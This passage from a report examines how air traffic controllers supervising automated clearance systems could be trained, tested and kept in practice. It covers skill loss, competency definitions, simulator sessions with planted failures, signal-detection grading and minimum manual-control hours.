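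A worse problem might be that new controllers never acquire some skills. Borst, Visser and colleagues report in *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection* that training in the Netherlands can take up to four years and that trainees learn largely by discovering what works. A trainee who mostly watches a machine would make fewer of these discoveries.

Borst and colleagues tested whether a good display could teach some of this. They trained 16 engineering students to solve conflicts, half of them with a display that showed which headings and speeds were safe and which would cause a conflict. After two sessions, all 16 worked with an ordinary radar display. The two groups performed about equally well, so training with the aid did no visible harm, and the students who had used it seemed to think more critically before acting. But the students had chosen every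 instruction themselves, and a few hours of training can't show what happens over a career.

People may also resist losing their skills. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She thought that operators' confidence that they can take over is part of what makes a responsible job bearable, and that without this confidence the work is very boring but still carries a lot of responsibility.

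### When the machine issues the clearances

Most of the attention experiments involved either pilots who kept their own aircraft separated or a tool that pointed out conflicts for the controller to solve, so the results need some adjustment before they can apply to a machine that does the controlling. MINIMA came closest to the systems Europe is planning, because its aircraft and ground system agreed on flight paths without the controller.

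The loss of awareness probably carries over best to automation, because it arises when controllers stop making the decisions, and it shouldn't matter much who makes them instead. According to the summary of the 2001 experiment, however, watching pilots and watching a machine may differ, for instance in how much the controller trusts them, and controllers might improve at monitoring with practice, since the experiment put them in an unfamiliar kind of airspace. The size of the delay could therefore change a good deal. But the loss of awareness was greatest in heavy traffic, which is the industry's main reason for wanting the automation.

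A supervising controller also has to look for something different. In the experiments, two aircraft on course to come too close were a conflict, and the right response was to report it. With a level 3 machine in charge, the machine might be about to solve the same conflict.

Suppose the two crossing airliners are four minutes from losing separation and the machine hasn't turned either of them. It may have missed the conflict, or it may be due to start the 10-degree turn in a minute. Stepping in now could be needless work, and the controller might even turn one aircraft while the machine turns the other, but waiting could lose the chance of a gentle turn. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied this kind of dilemma with controllers, pilots and dispatchers, whom they had briefed on a future system in which the controller deals only with exceptions. People who control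 by hand don't face it, because they know their own plans. The experiments that measured response times didn't include this dilemma either, so those times may understate how long a real supervisor would hesitate.

Showing the controller what the machine intends would remove some of the doubt, and the Bluebird simulator already allows this. The controller also has to understand the plans. Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a pace they can follow, even when this is less efficient. By that standard, Falcon's highly optimised paths would be hard to supervise, while Mallard's choices from a list of controllers' own solutions would be easier.

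Trust calibration carries over less well, because it depends on seeing mistakes. Users of a tool that is wrong one time in ten can learn from its mistakes on every shift. If a machine instead issued 80 clearances an hour and made one bad one in every 100,000, a controller who supervised it for 80 hours a month would meet a bad clearance about once every 16 months, and might not notice it. The informal sharing that Procter and Rouncefield saw would then matter much more, because a group of 50 such controllers would meet a bad clearance about every ten days, which is often enough to learn from if somebody notices it and tells the others. Two other safeguards from their study would also weaken. Comparing one tool with another helps only if they don't make the same errors, and a rule against relying on tools alone for a decision does little when the machine makes the decision.

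Bainbridge also warned that an automatic system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and argued that such systems should be designed to fail obviously. A controlling machine could meet this requirement by openly handing back three aircraft and keeping the rest. If it kept them all while its predictions slowly got worse, a controller who had seen acceptable results for months would be badly placed to notice.

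These findings do not prove that an automated sector would be less safe overall. The danger depends on how often the controller has to take over and how often a takeover goes wrong. If lost attention and skill made each takeover three times as likely to go wrong, but takeovers were needed only a third as often, the number of failed takeovers would stay the same. The machine might also prevent some of the mistakes that controllers make today. The experiments partly measure how often takeovers go wrong, mostly in short simulations with highly practised people. Finding out how often takeovers are needed would require running the machine for far longer than anyone has so far, and counting the cases in which it needed help and nobody realised.

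## Which competencies would a supervising controller need?

If controllers are to step in when a machine fails, the competencies they need must be defined precisely enough to teach and assess. ICAO's ten competencies don't provide that definition, because they assume that a person gives the clearances. European researchers have worked on the problem for about two decades, mostly by asking experts what the future job will demand.

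### AUTOPACE and the controller of 2050

AUTOPACE, the project that addressed this question most directly, ran from March 2016 to February 2018 with just under €600,000 in EU funding. CRIDA, the research centre of the Spanish air navigation service provider ENAIRE, led a group that included universities in Granada, Madrid, Bologna and Belgrade. The group studied en-route control in 2050, assuming that controllers would mostly monitor the system and rarely intervene.

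The partners started with the division of work between person and machine, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, the project's official summary. Nobody knows how capable automation will be in 2050, so they described medium and high levels of automation and gave the controller different responsibilities at each. They considered both normal and non-nominal situations.

Next the partners built a psychological model of the controller from established theories of attention as a limited resource, which let them estimate how much mental work each version of the job would involve. Psychologists often divide situational awareness into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. In AUTOPACE's model, most of a future controller's effort would go into comprehension and projection. With the two crossing airliners, for example, the supervising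 controller would spend little effort finding them on the screen and most of it understanding that they are in conflict, that the machine has not yet turned either of them, and where each will be if it does.

The two dangers in the model were the out-of-the-loop problem and "fear of automation", the stress of knowing that the system might fail. The attention experiments were not designed to measure this stress.

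The partners used the roles and the model to work out new competencies and a catalogue of training methods. They then searched their scenarios for hazards and changed the training where it could reduce them. They recommended changes to the system or operating procedures for hazards that training could not remove.

That last step is the most useful part of the method because it allows for problems that no competency can solve. Suppose a level 4 system leaves its approved scope without raising an alert, and nothing on the screen looks odd. Vigilance training would not help the controller notice. Somebody would have to redesign the system, and a list of competencies drawn up without a hazard assessment would hide that need by making the controller responsible for the problem.

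AUTOPACE recommended psychological as well as technical training. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Facilitating the automation pace* divides the psychological training into cognitive and non-cognitive parts. Cognitive training would teach controllers to use the right thinking processes for monitoring. Non-cognitive training would include biofeedback, which uses body measurements to teach people to recognise changes in their own state. Controllers could then tell when their performance was slipping and react.

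There is good reason to want this, because the controllers in the FAA's monitoring experiment did not notice that they had lost track of the traffic. But biofeedback might not catch that problem. It may detect tiredness or stress, but a calm, alert controller can still not know which aircraft is about to climb.

The project was planned as early-stage research. It started at level 0 of the scale that research funders use to rate how close an idea is to practical use, and aimed to reach level 1, where the basic principles are in place. The partners wrote hypotheses about workload and a preliminary plan for testing them, but left the testing to later research. They judged the benefits for capacity and cost qualitatively. The SESAR Joint Undertaking considers the results ready for applied research, which is fair, but they are not a tested standard.

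### Thirteen skills for 2035 to 2040

Engage 2, a SESAR-funded network for sharing knowledge about air traffic research, looked at a nearer period, 2035 to 2040. In its *Skill transformation map*, Takacs (2025) asked which skills people in the sector would need in those years. Takacs used "backcasting", which starts from an imagined future and works back to the steps that would lead there. In the scenario closest to supervision, AI carries out a range of traffic management tasks by itself while people supervise and coordinate.

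Ten senior researchers and five students discussed the scenarios in separate online workshops, and another six researchers and 24 students filled in a survey. Takacs then asked an instructor who trains controllers what a controller would need each of the resulting skills for and how it would differ from today's version. The instructor, the only one of the 46 participants to take part in that role, added further skills, including stress tolerance and a holistic view of the situation.

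The map has 13 skills. Most have a rough equivalent among ICAO's ten competencies.

| Skills on the Engage 2 map | Closest ICAO competency |
|---|---|
| Situational awareness; holistic understanding | Situational awareness |
| Verbal communication | Communication |
| Coordination and organisation; collaboration | Coordination; teamwork |
| Adaptability | Management of non-routine situations |
| Stress tolerance; vigilance and tolerance to monotony | Self-management |
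| Planning | Traffic and capacity management |
| Understanding human behaviour and needs | None |
| Predicting the system's behaviour; human-AI teaming; explainability and trust | None |

Supervision adds the three skills in the last row, which are also the vaguest. An instructor could not assess someone on "human-AI teaming" without knowing what a good team member does. "Explainability" is not strictly a controller's skill, since the designers have to provide the explanation and the controller has to use it.

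The instructor's comments are more useful than the labels. Situational awareness will still matter, but the test will be how quickly the controller can "jump back in" after the machine has been doing the work. Controllers already know monotony from quiet night shifts, and under heavy automation they would face it all the time. Emergencies may become rarer, but the instructor expected each one to startle controllers more because they would be less used to them, and they would have to recover before they could do anything useful.

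The map leaves out separation and conflict resolution, the core of the present job. That doesn't mean the instructor thought they would disappear, since the list came mainly from researchers and students who were asked what would be new. Takacs also reprints a list of more than 30 entries from two earlier European projects, Skill-UP and HAIKU. This longer list includes separation techniques, scanning and speed perception, along with "knowledge of traditional methodologies" to guard against skill loss. It also includes entries as broad as flexibility and logical reasoning, which would suit almost any responsible job.

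Takacs acknowledges that the samples were small and drawn from the network's own contacts, so the results may not generalise. She also warns that a skill can keep its name and its importance while the behaviour behind it changes completely. A regulator that compared only the headings of an old and a new framework could easily miss such a change.

The workshop researchers also proposed that some of the new knowledge should go to a "data manager" in the operations room, who would be trained in data science and quality assurance. The data manager would help with decisions but would not need to know how controllers separate aircraft. This role would suit problems that develop slowly, such as climb predictions getting a little worse each month, because they show up in the data long before a controller could see them, but it would not help with a wrong turn that has to be corrected in 100 seconds.

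### What DLR's controllers and pilots expected

More than a decade earlier, DLR researchers on the Aviator 2030 project had asked working professionals the narrower question of which abilities future controllers and pilots would need, so that employers could change their selection tests in time. An ability here is something fairly basic that a recruiter can test for, such as noticing small differences quickly. Training builds competencies on top of these abilities.

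Eißfeldt's *Not quite the same* describes two rounds of ratings. In the first, experienced controllers and pilots spent several days in workshops imagining the future system, then rated the level of each ability it would require on a scale from 1 to 7. Each point was tied to examples. For oral comprehension, a low rating meant understanding a television commercial and a high rating meant understanding a lecture on metaphysics. The scale also showed the ratings for today's jobs, so participants could see whether they were predicting a rise or a fall.

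Overall, they expected little change in the mental abilities a controller needs. They predicted that "problem sensitivity" (noticing that something is wrong or about to go wrong) and "speed of closure" (quickly making sense of scattered information) would become much more important. They expected memorisation, originality and spatial orientation to matter much less.

In the second round, five German controllers with an average of 30 years' experience and 15 airline pilots worked through three simulated scenarios of about 45 minutes each. In the future scenarios, pilots took over responsibility for separation in some airspace and handed it back when they left. The controllers rated speed of closure lower for these scenarios than for present-day operation, which contradicts the workshop, but five controllers are too few to settle the disagreement. Only four of the 21 cognitive abilities differed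 significantly for the controllers, and chance alone would produce about one significant difference.

The lower ranking of "time sharing", the ability to switch between several tasks, does fit a supervisory job. Controllers had put it at the top of the list in every earlier study, but in the future scenario it fell to the bottom of the top ten. That makes sense for someone with fewer aircraft to talk to, though they would need the skill again at once if a machine failed. An employer that stopped selecting for it would be planning only for times when the machines work.

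Eißfeldt drew on the project as a whole to propose a new requirement called operational monitoring. It means responsibly following information from an automated system when there is no immediate need to act, while being ready to take over completely at any moment. He describes it as a combination of problem sensitivity, situational awareness, decision making and vigilance.

This is a better definition of supervision than anything on the Engage 2 map because it includes readiness to take over, so someone who watches attentively but couldn't run the sector would not qualify. However, DLR's future scenarios gave responsibility for separation to pilots, not to a machine that issues clearances. The ratings also record what participants thought the work demanded, not whether people with more of an ability supervise better.

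### Five competencies, defined

Five competencies recur in these projects or follow from the roles in SESAR's roadmap. Assessors would need more precise definitions of them than the lists provide.

**Knowing the system's limits** means being able to tell whether the machine can handle the traffic and weather now and over the next half hour or so. A controller can learn the approved scope from a manual, but UK controllers today learn the weak spots inside that scope from experience and from each other. The Engage 2 researchers wanted future operators to study system architecture, but only some of that would help. For example, one Bluebird agent ran too slowly, and a supervisor would have needed to know how far ahead it could plan, but not how its algorithm worked.

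**Validating a proposal under time pressure** means deciding, before the clearance is due, whether the proposal is safe and acceptable, and replacing it if it is not. This is the central task at level 2. Alessia Golfetti, of the firm that coordinates Engage 2, expects it to spread through aviation, and says in ATC Network's *The future of work in aviation between Artificial Intelligence and automation* that operators will need to assess critically what algorithms suggest. The time limit is essential to the definition because almost any qualified controller could find the fault in a bad clearance given ten minutes. With the two crossing airliners, the controller has three minutes at most and must also look after other aircraft.

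**Deciding what to delegate** means choosing which flights to give the machine, and when to take them back, by predicting which ones it will handle badly. This is the main decision at level 3 and in any scheme that divides the aircraft between controller and machine, but it is not on the Engage 2 map. It is also hard to mark. An assessor could fairly fail a trainee for delegating a flight that everyone considers hard, but would have little basis for marking decisions about flights of middling difficulty, on which the controllers in de Rooij's study disagreed.

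**Detecting failure** means noticing that the machine is not doing what it should, including when no alarm has sounded. The controller has to know how the machine should behave, including how early it normally acts on a conflict. The Engage 2 skill of predicting the system's behaviour is therefore part of this competency.

**Taking over** means rebuilding an accurate picture of the traffic and getting the aircraft back onto clearances that would keep them apart without further help, using whatever tools still work. The size of the task depends on how much the controller had delegated. Fifteen aircraft make 105 pairs. A controller who had kept three aircraft and delegated twelve would have had reason to watch only the 39 pairs that involved those three. On taking over, the controller must also check the other 66. Most of them can be dismissed quickly because the aircraft are at different levels,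 but the controller has to do this while still startled.

The Engage 2 researchers described a less drastic form of taking over, in which the controller reduces the automation to a level that a person can manage. For example, a controller might stop the system from changing aircraft's flight levels but let it keep handing flights to the next sector. This would often be better than taking over completely, but the controller must know which functions can be switched off without affecting the others, and the designers must have made it possible to switch them off separately.

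### One competency written out

A provider using ICAO's format would have to be specific about any of these. The example below shows how validation might look in that format. Its numbers are invented, and no authority has adopted it.

The competency could be called *clearance validation* and described as "decides in time whether a clearance proposed by the system is safe and suitable, and replaces it if not". Its observable behaviours might be that the controller:

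1. identifies the conflict or request that the proposal is meant to deal with;
2. checks the expected gap between the aircraft without relying only on the tool that made the proposal;
3. checks for new conflicts along the changed path;
4. checks that the aircraft can fly the instruction and that the result fits what the next sector has agreed;
5. approves sound proposals without needless changes;
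6. rejects or amends faulty ones and gives a safe alternative in time;
7. gives a simple, safe instruction of their own when there is too little time to check;
8. confirms that the aircraft is doing what was approved;
9. reports proposals that were wrong or hard to explain.

Suppose the machine proposes turning the northbound airliner 10 degrees right. The proposal fails the controller's second check because the aircraft would pass less than 3 miles apart, so the controller turns the airliner 10 degrees left instead. A proposed turn of 5 degrees left is harder to judge, because the aircraft would pass 5.4 miles apart, which is legal but leaves little margin. The unit would have to specify the margin it wants, or assessors would mark the same decision differently.

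The conditions would include traffic up to the sector's maximum, all typical weather, and proposals that leave the controller one to five minutes to act. The controller would have no help from an instructor. Faulty proposals would appear only in the simulator, mixed in with sound ones.

The unit's standard would refer to its operations manual for separation and to its agreements with neighbouring sectors. It might then require the controller to catch all of 30 faulty proposals, spread over several sessions, and to approve at least nine out of ten sound ones without unnecessary changes. The test needs this many faulty proposals because a controller who catches nine faults in ten would have a 59 percent chance of catching all of them if there were five, but only about a 4 percent chance if there were 30.

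The first four behaviours are hard to see, because a controller presses the same button whether or not they have checked the proposal. The planted faults are meant to reveal who has checked. The unit also needs the requirement about sound proposals, because a trainee could otherwise pass by rejecting everything, which would make the tool useless.

### Which present competencies have to stay

Providers will be tempted to drop old competencies to make room for new ones. *Competency Modeling in a Digital Age* (Ficke, Brown and Chaparro Osman, 2025) offers a way to make that decision, based on work on a competency model for pilots of electric air taxis. The model links each competency to tasks, and each task to the knowledge and skills it needs, so when automation changes a task, designers can remove, revise or add items without rebuilding the whole model.

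Automation can remove some tasks from training. On certain electric aircraft with eight rotors, only software can control the rotors, so pilots don't need to learn to do it. Automated landing made it possible to train people with little flying experience to operate the Predator military drone. In other jobs, such as cyber security, AI adds to the work, so training has to grow.

Controllers fit neither group well, because the machine would take over work that people can do and sometimes hand it back. A controller may have to take back 12 aircraft, whereas no pilot will be asked to take back eight rotors. A sensible rule would be to drop a competency only when nobody will have to perform the task or judge whether the machine did it properly.

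By that rule, controllers still need competency in separation and conflict resolution at every level where they approve clearances or have to take over. A reasonable objection is that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. A display could show the closest distance a proposed turn would produce, and a person needs no skill in vectoring to see that 8 miles is more than 5.

The objection holds as long as the display is right. But the displayed distance may well come from the same predictions of wind and speed as the proposal, and if those are wrong, a check against the display will be wrong too. A trained controller can also apply the rule of thumb for right-angled crossings to the two airliners, which takes a few seconds and no software. It would miss a small error but catch one that brings aircraft dangerously close.

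A person who only reads the display also can't suggest an alternative after rejecting a proposal. With the crossing airliners, they might reject the correct turn because it looks more dangerous. DLR's participants rated the ability to picture future movements above 6 out of 7 for controllers today and expected it to matter slightly more in future, although they thought other mental abilities would matter less.

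Sources disagree more about spoken communication. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects voice to stop being the main means of communication because machines will exchange routine messages. In the Engage 2 survey, both researchers and students rated communication between people among the least important of the listed skills. But the instructor thought it would be crucial in emergencies, and DLR's participants rated speech-related abilities as more important for the future, even though they expected data link to replace much of the talking.

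These views can be reconciled, because voice communication will probably take up much less of the working day but matter just as much when something goes badly wrong. The instructor worried that controllers would lose the habits of using standard phrases and read-backs, which help catch misunderstandings. Controllers might also be talking to people they don't usually deal with, such as a ground coordinator instead of a pilot, who may use different terms. So a provider can't judge how much training radio work needs from the hours controllers spend on it.

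Detailed local knowledge is the competency most at risk. The Engage 2 participants expected the sector to value broad knowledge over deep knowledge of one area. The students cited remote towers, where a controller handles several airports by camera and can't know each of them as well as a controller based there. SESAR's roadmap suggests a similar shift.

This creates a trade-off for supervision. A broadly trained controller is easier to move around and may understand the automation better, but has less of the local knowledge needed to justify overruling it. Either that knowledge has to be built into the automation or the unit has to keep someone on hand who has it. Otherwise, the fourth behaviour in the illustration would become a formality.

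The choice also depends on who is being trained. Skill-UP's *Tower ATCOs future profiles*, on SKYbrary, describes three people moving into remote tower work: a new entrant, an experienced controller who has to be retrained, and an instructor who has to learn enough to teach the new job. A unit with supervising controllers would have to train the same three kinds of people. The experienced controller could validate clearances from the first day, because she has spent years issuing them, and would mainly need to learn the machine. The instructor would have to judge whether someone else had really checked a proposal, which no instructor has had to do before. The new entrant would have to learn to control traffic by hand in order to supervise a machine that does it, and would then get few chances to use that skill.

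## How can oversight skills be trained, tested and kept up?

A controller who learned to control by hand and then spent most shifts watching a machine would need regular practice at taking back control of the traffic. UK controllers already practise for rare events. *Air Traffic Controllers* (2024), published by the UK's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), covers refresher training for "abnormal and emergency situations", including those that controllers rarely meet and for which they have not developed automatic skills. The failure of a machine that had worked well for months would be one such situation.

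The CAA recommends running these exercises in teams wherever possible. This suits takeovers well because one controller can rebuild a picture of the traffic while a colleague phones the neighbouring sectors and asks them to hold aircraft back.

### Sessions in which the machine fails

In a simulator session for supervising controllers, the instructor would let the machine control a busy sector and then plant a failure without warning. If the machine stops altogether, the controller practises rebuilding a mental picture of the traffic. If it turns an airliner right instead of left, the controller practises spotting a wrong clearance while a gentle correction is still possible. If it fails to issue a needed turn, the controller has to notice the omission without any change on the screen to draw attention to it. If its climb predictions get a little worse every few minutes, the controller has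 to compare the aircraft's actual climbs with the predicted ones.

Simulator instructors already have some of the techniques for teaching oversight. The CAA expects their refresher training to cover pausing the clock and letting errors develop so that trainees learn to correct them. An instructor could pause the exercise a minute after a failure, ask which pairs of aircraft are now in conflict, and then restart it.

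Practice takeovers should also interrupt other work. The automated system might fail while the controller is on the phone to the next sector and a pilot is waiting for a reply. In early sessions, the controller could take over three aircraft with half a minute's notice, and in later ones, twelve with no notice. Some sessions should contain no failure, or controllers will learn to expect one.

Controllers also need to know how the machine works and where it goes wrong. Procter and Rouncefield suggest training them in an AI agent's methods, limits and performance criteria, and AUTOPACE would also train them to recognise their own lapses. The machine's real mistakes would be the best teaching material. If the 50 controllers in the earlier example noticed and reported every bad clearance, the unit would have about three dozen a year to replay in the simulator.

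A display can also teach some of the logic. Borst and colleagues trained students with one that shows every heading and speed a chosen aircraft can fly. For each nearby aircraft, it marks a triangle of headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. This makes it easy to see why controllers usually send the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster one, which takes only a small turn and leaves more free space around the chosen heading.

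Students who had trained with the display did no better overall than the others, but they tended to wait longer before acting and occasionally solved conflicts that differed from those they had practised. The students could only change headings, and all the aircraft were at one level. The display explained the geometry of the conflict, not a machine's choices, so a version for supervisors would have to show which solutions the machine had rejected and why.

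### What Maastricht's training tools record

Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre has built several tools to train controllers, though not to teach supervision. ATC Network's *Eurocontrol MUAC demonstrates training developments at Airspace World 2026* (2026) describes speech recognition that captures what trainees say on the radio, scoring software, and eye-tracking that shows how they scan the screen. A replay tool merges these records for the debriefing. The next version of the centre's assessment software will use AI to fill in draft reports with the scores and the instructor's transcribed comments.

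Speech recognition also lets trainees practise alone, because the simulator needs fewer people to play the pilots. This could make it much easier to arrange frequent sessions with planted failures.

The centre has not published evidence that the tools make controllers better. According to ATC Network's *EUROCONTROL MUAC marks significant milestone in student air traffic controller training*, all ten students on its first in-house preparatory course went on to the next phase. But the course was new, the students came from a new initial training provider, and there was no comparison group, so the result is weak evidence about the tools. In a paper on pilots, Niehorster and colleagues (2020) warned that easier collection of eye-tracking data does not automatically lead to useful applications, and that researchers had done little to make the data useful to trainees, instructors or assessors.

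These tools would also have less to record when a machine does the controlling, because a supervising controller may say almost nothing on the radio and issue few clearances. That leaves mainly eye-tracking, which NATS has used for years to inform training. NATS's *Eyes in the sky* (2024) suggests that measuring a controller's scan in real time might indicate situational awareness, and that pupil size might show when someone needs a rest. But in the FAA's monitoring experiment, controllers lost track of the traffic while their glances hardly changed. Eye-tracking can show whether a controller looked at an aircraft, but not whether they understood what was about to happen.

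### Grading someone who does nothing

An attentive controller and an inattentive one can look the same, so examiners have to mix faulty clearances in with sound ones and record how the controller responds to both. Each decision then has one of four outcomes, because the controller can accept or reject a clearance that is either sound or faulty.

| | Controller steps in | Controller lets it go |
|---|---|---|
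| Faulty clearance | Hit | Miss |
| Sound clearance | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Tests have to count false alarms as well as misses. Otherwise a controller could pass by overriding everything. On shift, each false alarm uses radio time and could contradict the machine's own instructions.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, combines the two rates into one measure of how well a person tells faulty from sound. The measure is d′ (d-prime) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 95 percent becomes about 1.64. Someone who guesses scores 0.

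Suppose one controller catches 90 percent of the faults and overrides 5 percent of the sound clearances, while another catches 95 percent but overrides 20 percent. The first has a d′ of 2.9 and the second 2.5, so the second is worse at telling good clearances from bad, and catches more faults only by being more suspicious of every clearance.

Examiners would have to add some rules. Every fault needs a deadline, because a controller who spots the wrong turn too late to correct it safely has missed it. A controller who spots it in time but then gives a dangerous instruction should not get full credit. Some of the sound clearances should look wrong, such as the correct left turn towards the other airliner, or false alarms will be too rare to measure. Experts should also agree in advance on which clearances are faulty, because instructors in Machine Basic Training agreed only moderately when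 Carvell and colleagues had them score the same runs.

Examiners can also ask questions about the traffic, as the FAA's researchers did by phone in their monitoring experiment. These would be most useful when there is nothing to correct.

### Why 59 failures

A regulator that wants 95 percent confidence that a controller misses fewer than 5 percent of failures can get it from a test of 59 failures, if the controller catches them all. A controller who misses exactly 5 percent has a 95 percent chance of catching each failure, so the chance of catching *n* in a row is 0.95 to the power *n*. This first drops below 5 percent at 59 failures, where it is 4.8 percent.

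Requiring a perfect score is harsh, because even a very good controller who misses only 1 percent of failures would have a 45 percent chance of missing at least one of the 59 planted failures and failing the exam. Allowing a miss or two makes the exam fairer but longer, as this table shows for an exam with one planted failure every ten minutes.

| Misses allowed | Failures needed | Length of exam | Chance that a controller who misses 1% passes |
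|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 10 hours | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 15.5 hours | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 21 hours | 87% |

At this rate, the three half-hour runs of NATS's basic exam could fit nine failures. A controller who caught all nine would have shown, with the same confidence, only that they miss fewer than 28 percent of failures. Showing a miss rate below 1 percent would require catching 299 failures in a row, which would take about 50 hours.

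The figure of 59 is also based on the assumption that all failures are equally hard to spot. If the exam mixed five kinds of failure, there would be about 12 of each. A controller who caught every one in the exam could still miss up to about a fifth of one kind, such as slow faults, on the job. No exam can measure how well people detect kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

Spreading the failures over time would make the testing manageable. A unit endorsement in the UK or the EU lasts at most three years, so a unit could plant five failures a quarter in a controller's simulator sessions and reach about 60 by the end. This would take less than an hour of simulator time each quarter. But combining the results assumes the controller's skill stayed the same for three years, and loss of skill is one of the things the exam is meant to detect.

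A provider would also need a common scheme for recording the results. NATS introduced one for its ordinary competence checks in May 2021. The previous scheme had no framework to measure competence against, and NATS's centres and towers had taken slightly different approaches, according to its *Changing the way we monitor controller competence* (2021).

In the UK, an exam of this kind would need approval from the CAA, which does not otherwise let units use a simulator to demonstrate competence at a unit endorsement assessment. With approval, a controller can use a simulator to demonstrate procedures that didn't come up during the assessment. Planted failures would fit that exception, because examiners would not plant them in live traffic.

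### When failures come too often

An exam with a failure every ten minutes tests controllers when they are expecting failures. On the job, if the machine got one clearance in 100,000 wrong, as in the earlier example, a controller supervising it for 80 hours a month would take about 77 years to encounter 59 wrong clearances.

A controller who expects faults looks harder for them and intervenes on weaker evidence. Back on shift, the same controller has good reasons to intervene less. A controller who overrode 5 percent of sound clearances would make about 5,000 needless interventions for every real fault, and would soon become more reluctant to intervene. If the controller with a d′ of 2.9 cut false alarms from 5 percent to 1 percent and remained just as good at telling faulty clearances from sound ones, the hit rate would fall from 90 to about 73 percent. In practice it might fall further,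 because people watching for something that very rarely happens also lose concentration.

A good exam result is therefore best treated as the most a controller is likely to achieve in ordinary work. Units could make exams more like ordinary work by planting failures rarely, in long sessions that otherwise look routine, without announcing which sessions contain them. But planting one failure an hour instead of six would lengthen the ten-hour exam to 59 hours. Units would also have to keep changing the failures, because controllers on the same watch tell each other what their tools get wrong.

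Measuring a unit's average performance takes less testing time per person than assessing each controller. If 50 controllers each faced two failures in a long, quiet session, the 100 results would give a fair estimate of the unit's average in realistic conditions. Two results per person would be too few to identify weak controllers, so a unit might use long, quiet sessions to measure its average and short, intense ones to assess individuals.

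### How many hours by hand?

Only regular practice can prevent controllers from losing skills, though tests can reveal the loss. Procter and Rouncefield give the UK minimum as 14 hours of controlling a month, but this figure does not appear in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340* (2015), which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU. Under the regulation, each provider writes a competence scheme for its unit and the regulator approves it. The scheme sets a minimum number of hours over a period of up to 12 months and limits the time a controller can go without working the sector to at most 90 days. The 14 hours are therefore probably the requirement at particular units, and only the CAA or the provider could confirm how widely it applies. The CAA does not allow a unit to revalidate the endorsement of a controller who has not worked the minimum hours.

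SKYbrary's *Minimum Hours in Position* (2025) describes what can happen to a controller who rarely practises, using a real case with details changed. The controller had moved to project work almost 15 years earlier and still controlled traffic a few days a month. After three weeks away, he saw a conflict between two aircraft on nearly opposite tracks well in advance. He turned them, but not enough, and they came too close. The same thing happened two months later.

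One case is weak evidence, but it differs from the pattern seen in pilots, whose grasp of the situation fades before their handling skills do. This controller still noticed the problem early, but he had lost the feel for how big a turn it needed. He would have passed an exam that tested only detection.

SKYbrary points out that sector traffic limits are based on the assumption that controllers can do routine tasks quickly. Traffic that a controller in regular practice would handle safely could overload someone out of practice.

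It is less clear whether supervising a machine should count towards the minimum. The regulation counts hours spent exercising the privileges of the endorsement, which means providing air traffic control on those sectors. Read literally, this might include supervising a machine that issues the clearances.

The rule for instructors suggests a stricter answer. An on-the-job instructor sits beside a trainee, watches the traffic and stands ready to take over, much as a supervising controller would with a machine. Under the regulation, instructing can make up at most half of the required hours, so an instructor at a unit that requires 150 must control traffic for at least 75. EASA's *When a total number of minimum hours to exercising the privileges* (2016) explains that the rule exists so that instructors control traffic "on their own" and don't keep their licence privileges just by instructing.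 By the same reasoning, no controller should be able to keep an endorsement just by watching a machine.

Suppose a centre requires each of its 100 controllers to control by hand for 14 hours a month, or 1,400 hours in total. A working position staffed around the clock provides about 730 hours a month, so the centre would have to keep about two positions manual day and night. Quiet night hours are poor practice, and if only the 16 busiest hours of the day counted, it would need about three. It would need more if planner work did not count as controlling, or if controllers had to keep up their skills on several groups of sectors, since practice on one group does little for skills on another.

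*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a similar rule for American nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, compared with 42 under a 14-hour monthly minimum. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every operator also takes an annual operating test and practises specified abnormal events.

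### Why a better machine may leave worse backups

Nobody has shown that 14 hours a month is enough, or more than enough, for a controller who spends their other hours on supervision. Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, model an organisation that uses people and an automated checking tool to catch errors, and must rely on the people alone when the tool fails. Their model isn't about air traffic control, but it offers a way to think about the question.

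In the model, human skill is a stock. Part of it is lost each period, and practice and training replenish it after a delay. The people and the tool provide independent evidence about whether an error is present, and the false-alarm rate is fixed at 5 percent. The organisation foresees the loss of skill, pays for any harm from missed errors, and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises the total cost.

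Gan and Gan then compare three organisations that differ only in the quality of their tool. In all three, the tool works for a long time and then fails.

| Checking tool | Routine work kept as practice | Errors caught while the tool works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
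| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

When the strongest tool first fails, the people using it catch about a fifth of the errors, not much more than the 13 percent that people without the specialist training would catch. This is because extra human skill prevents very few errors when the tool catches nearly everything, so such skill is rarely worth paying for. The organisation with the strongest tool still does better on average, missing 8.8 percent of errors over the long run compared with 15 percent for the one with the weakest tool. It does much worse only when its tool fails.

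A provider could therefore make sensible decisions about cost and safety and still end up with controllers who can't take over. Gan and Gan propose a minimum standard that applies however likely a failure is. In their example, requiring people to be able to catch at least half of the errors at any moment adds nothing to the costs of the first two organisations and about 15 percent to those of the third.

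They also calculate how much skill an organisation needs in reserve while it waits for new training to take effect. If it loses 10 percent of its skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, it has to start with 1.37 times the skill it needs. Control room failures last minutes or hours, while training takes months, so controllers must already have nearly all the skill they need when the system fails.

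Accepting more false alarms during a failure would also help. If the people in the third organisation flagged 20 percent of sound cases instead of 5 percent, they would catch 50.6 percent of the errors at the start. Controllers could do the equivalent by separating aircraft at the slightest doubt and restricting traffic into the sector, which would cause delays but give them some protection.

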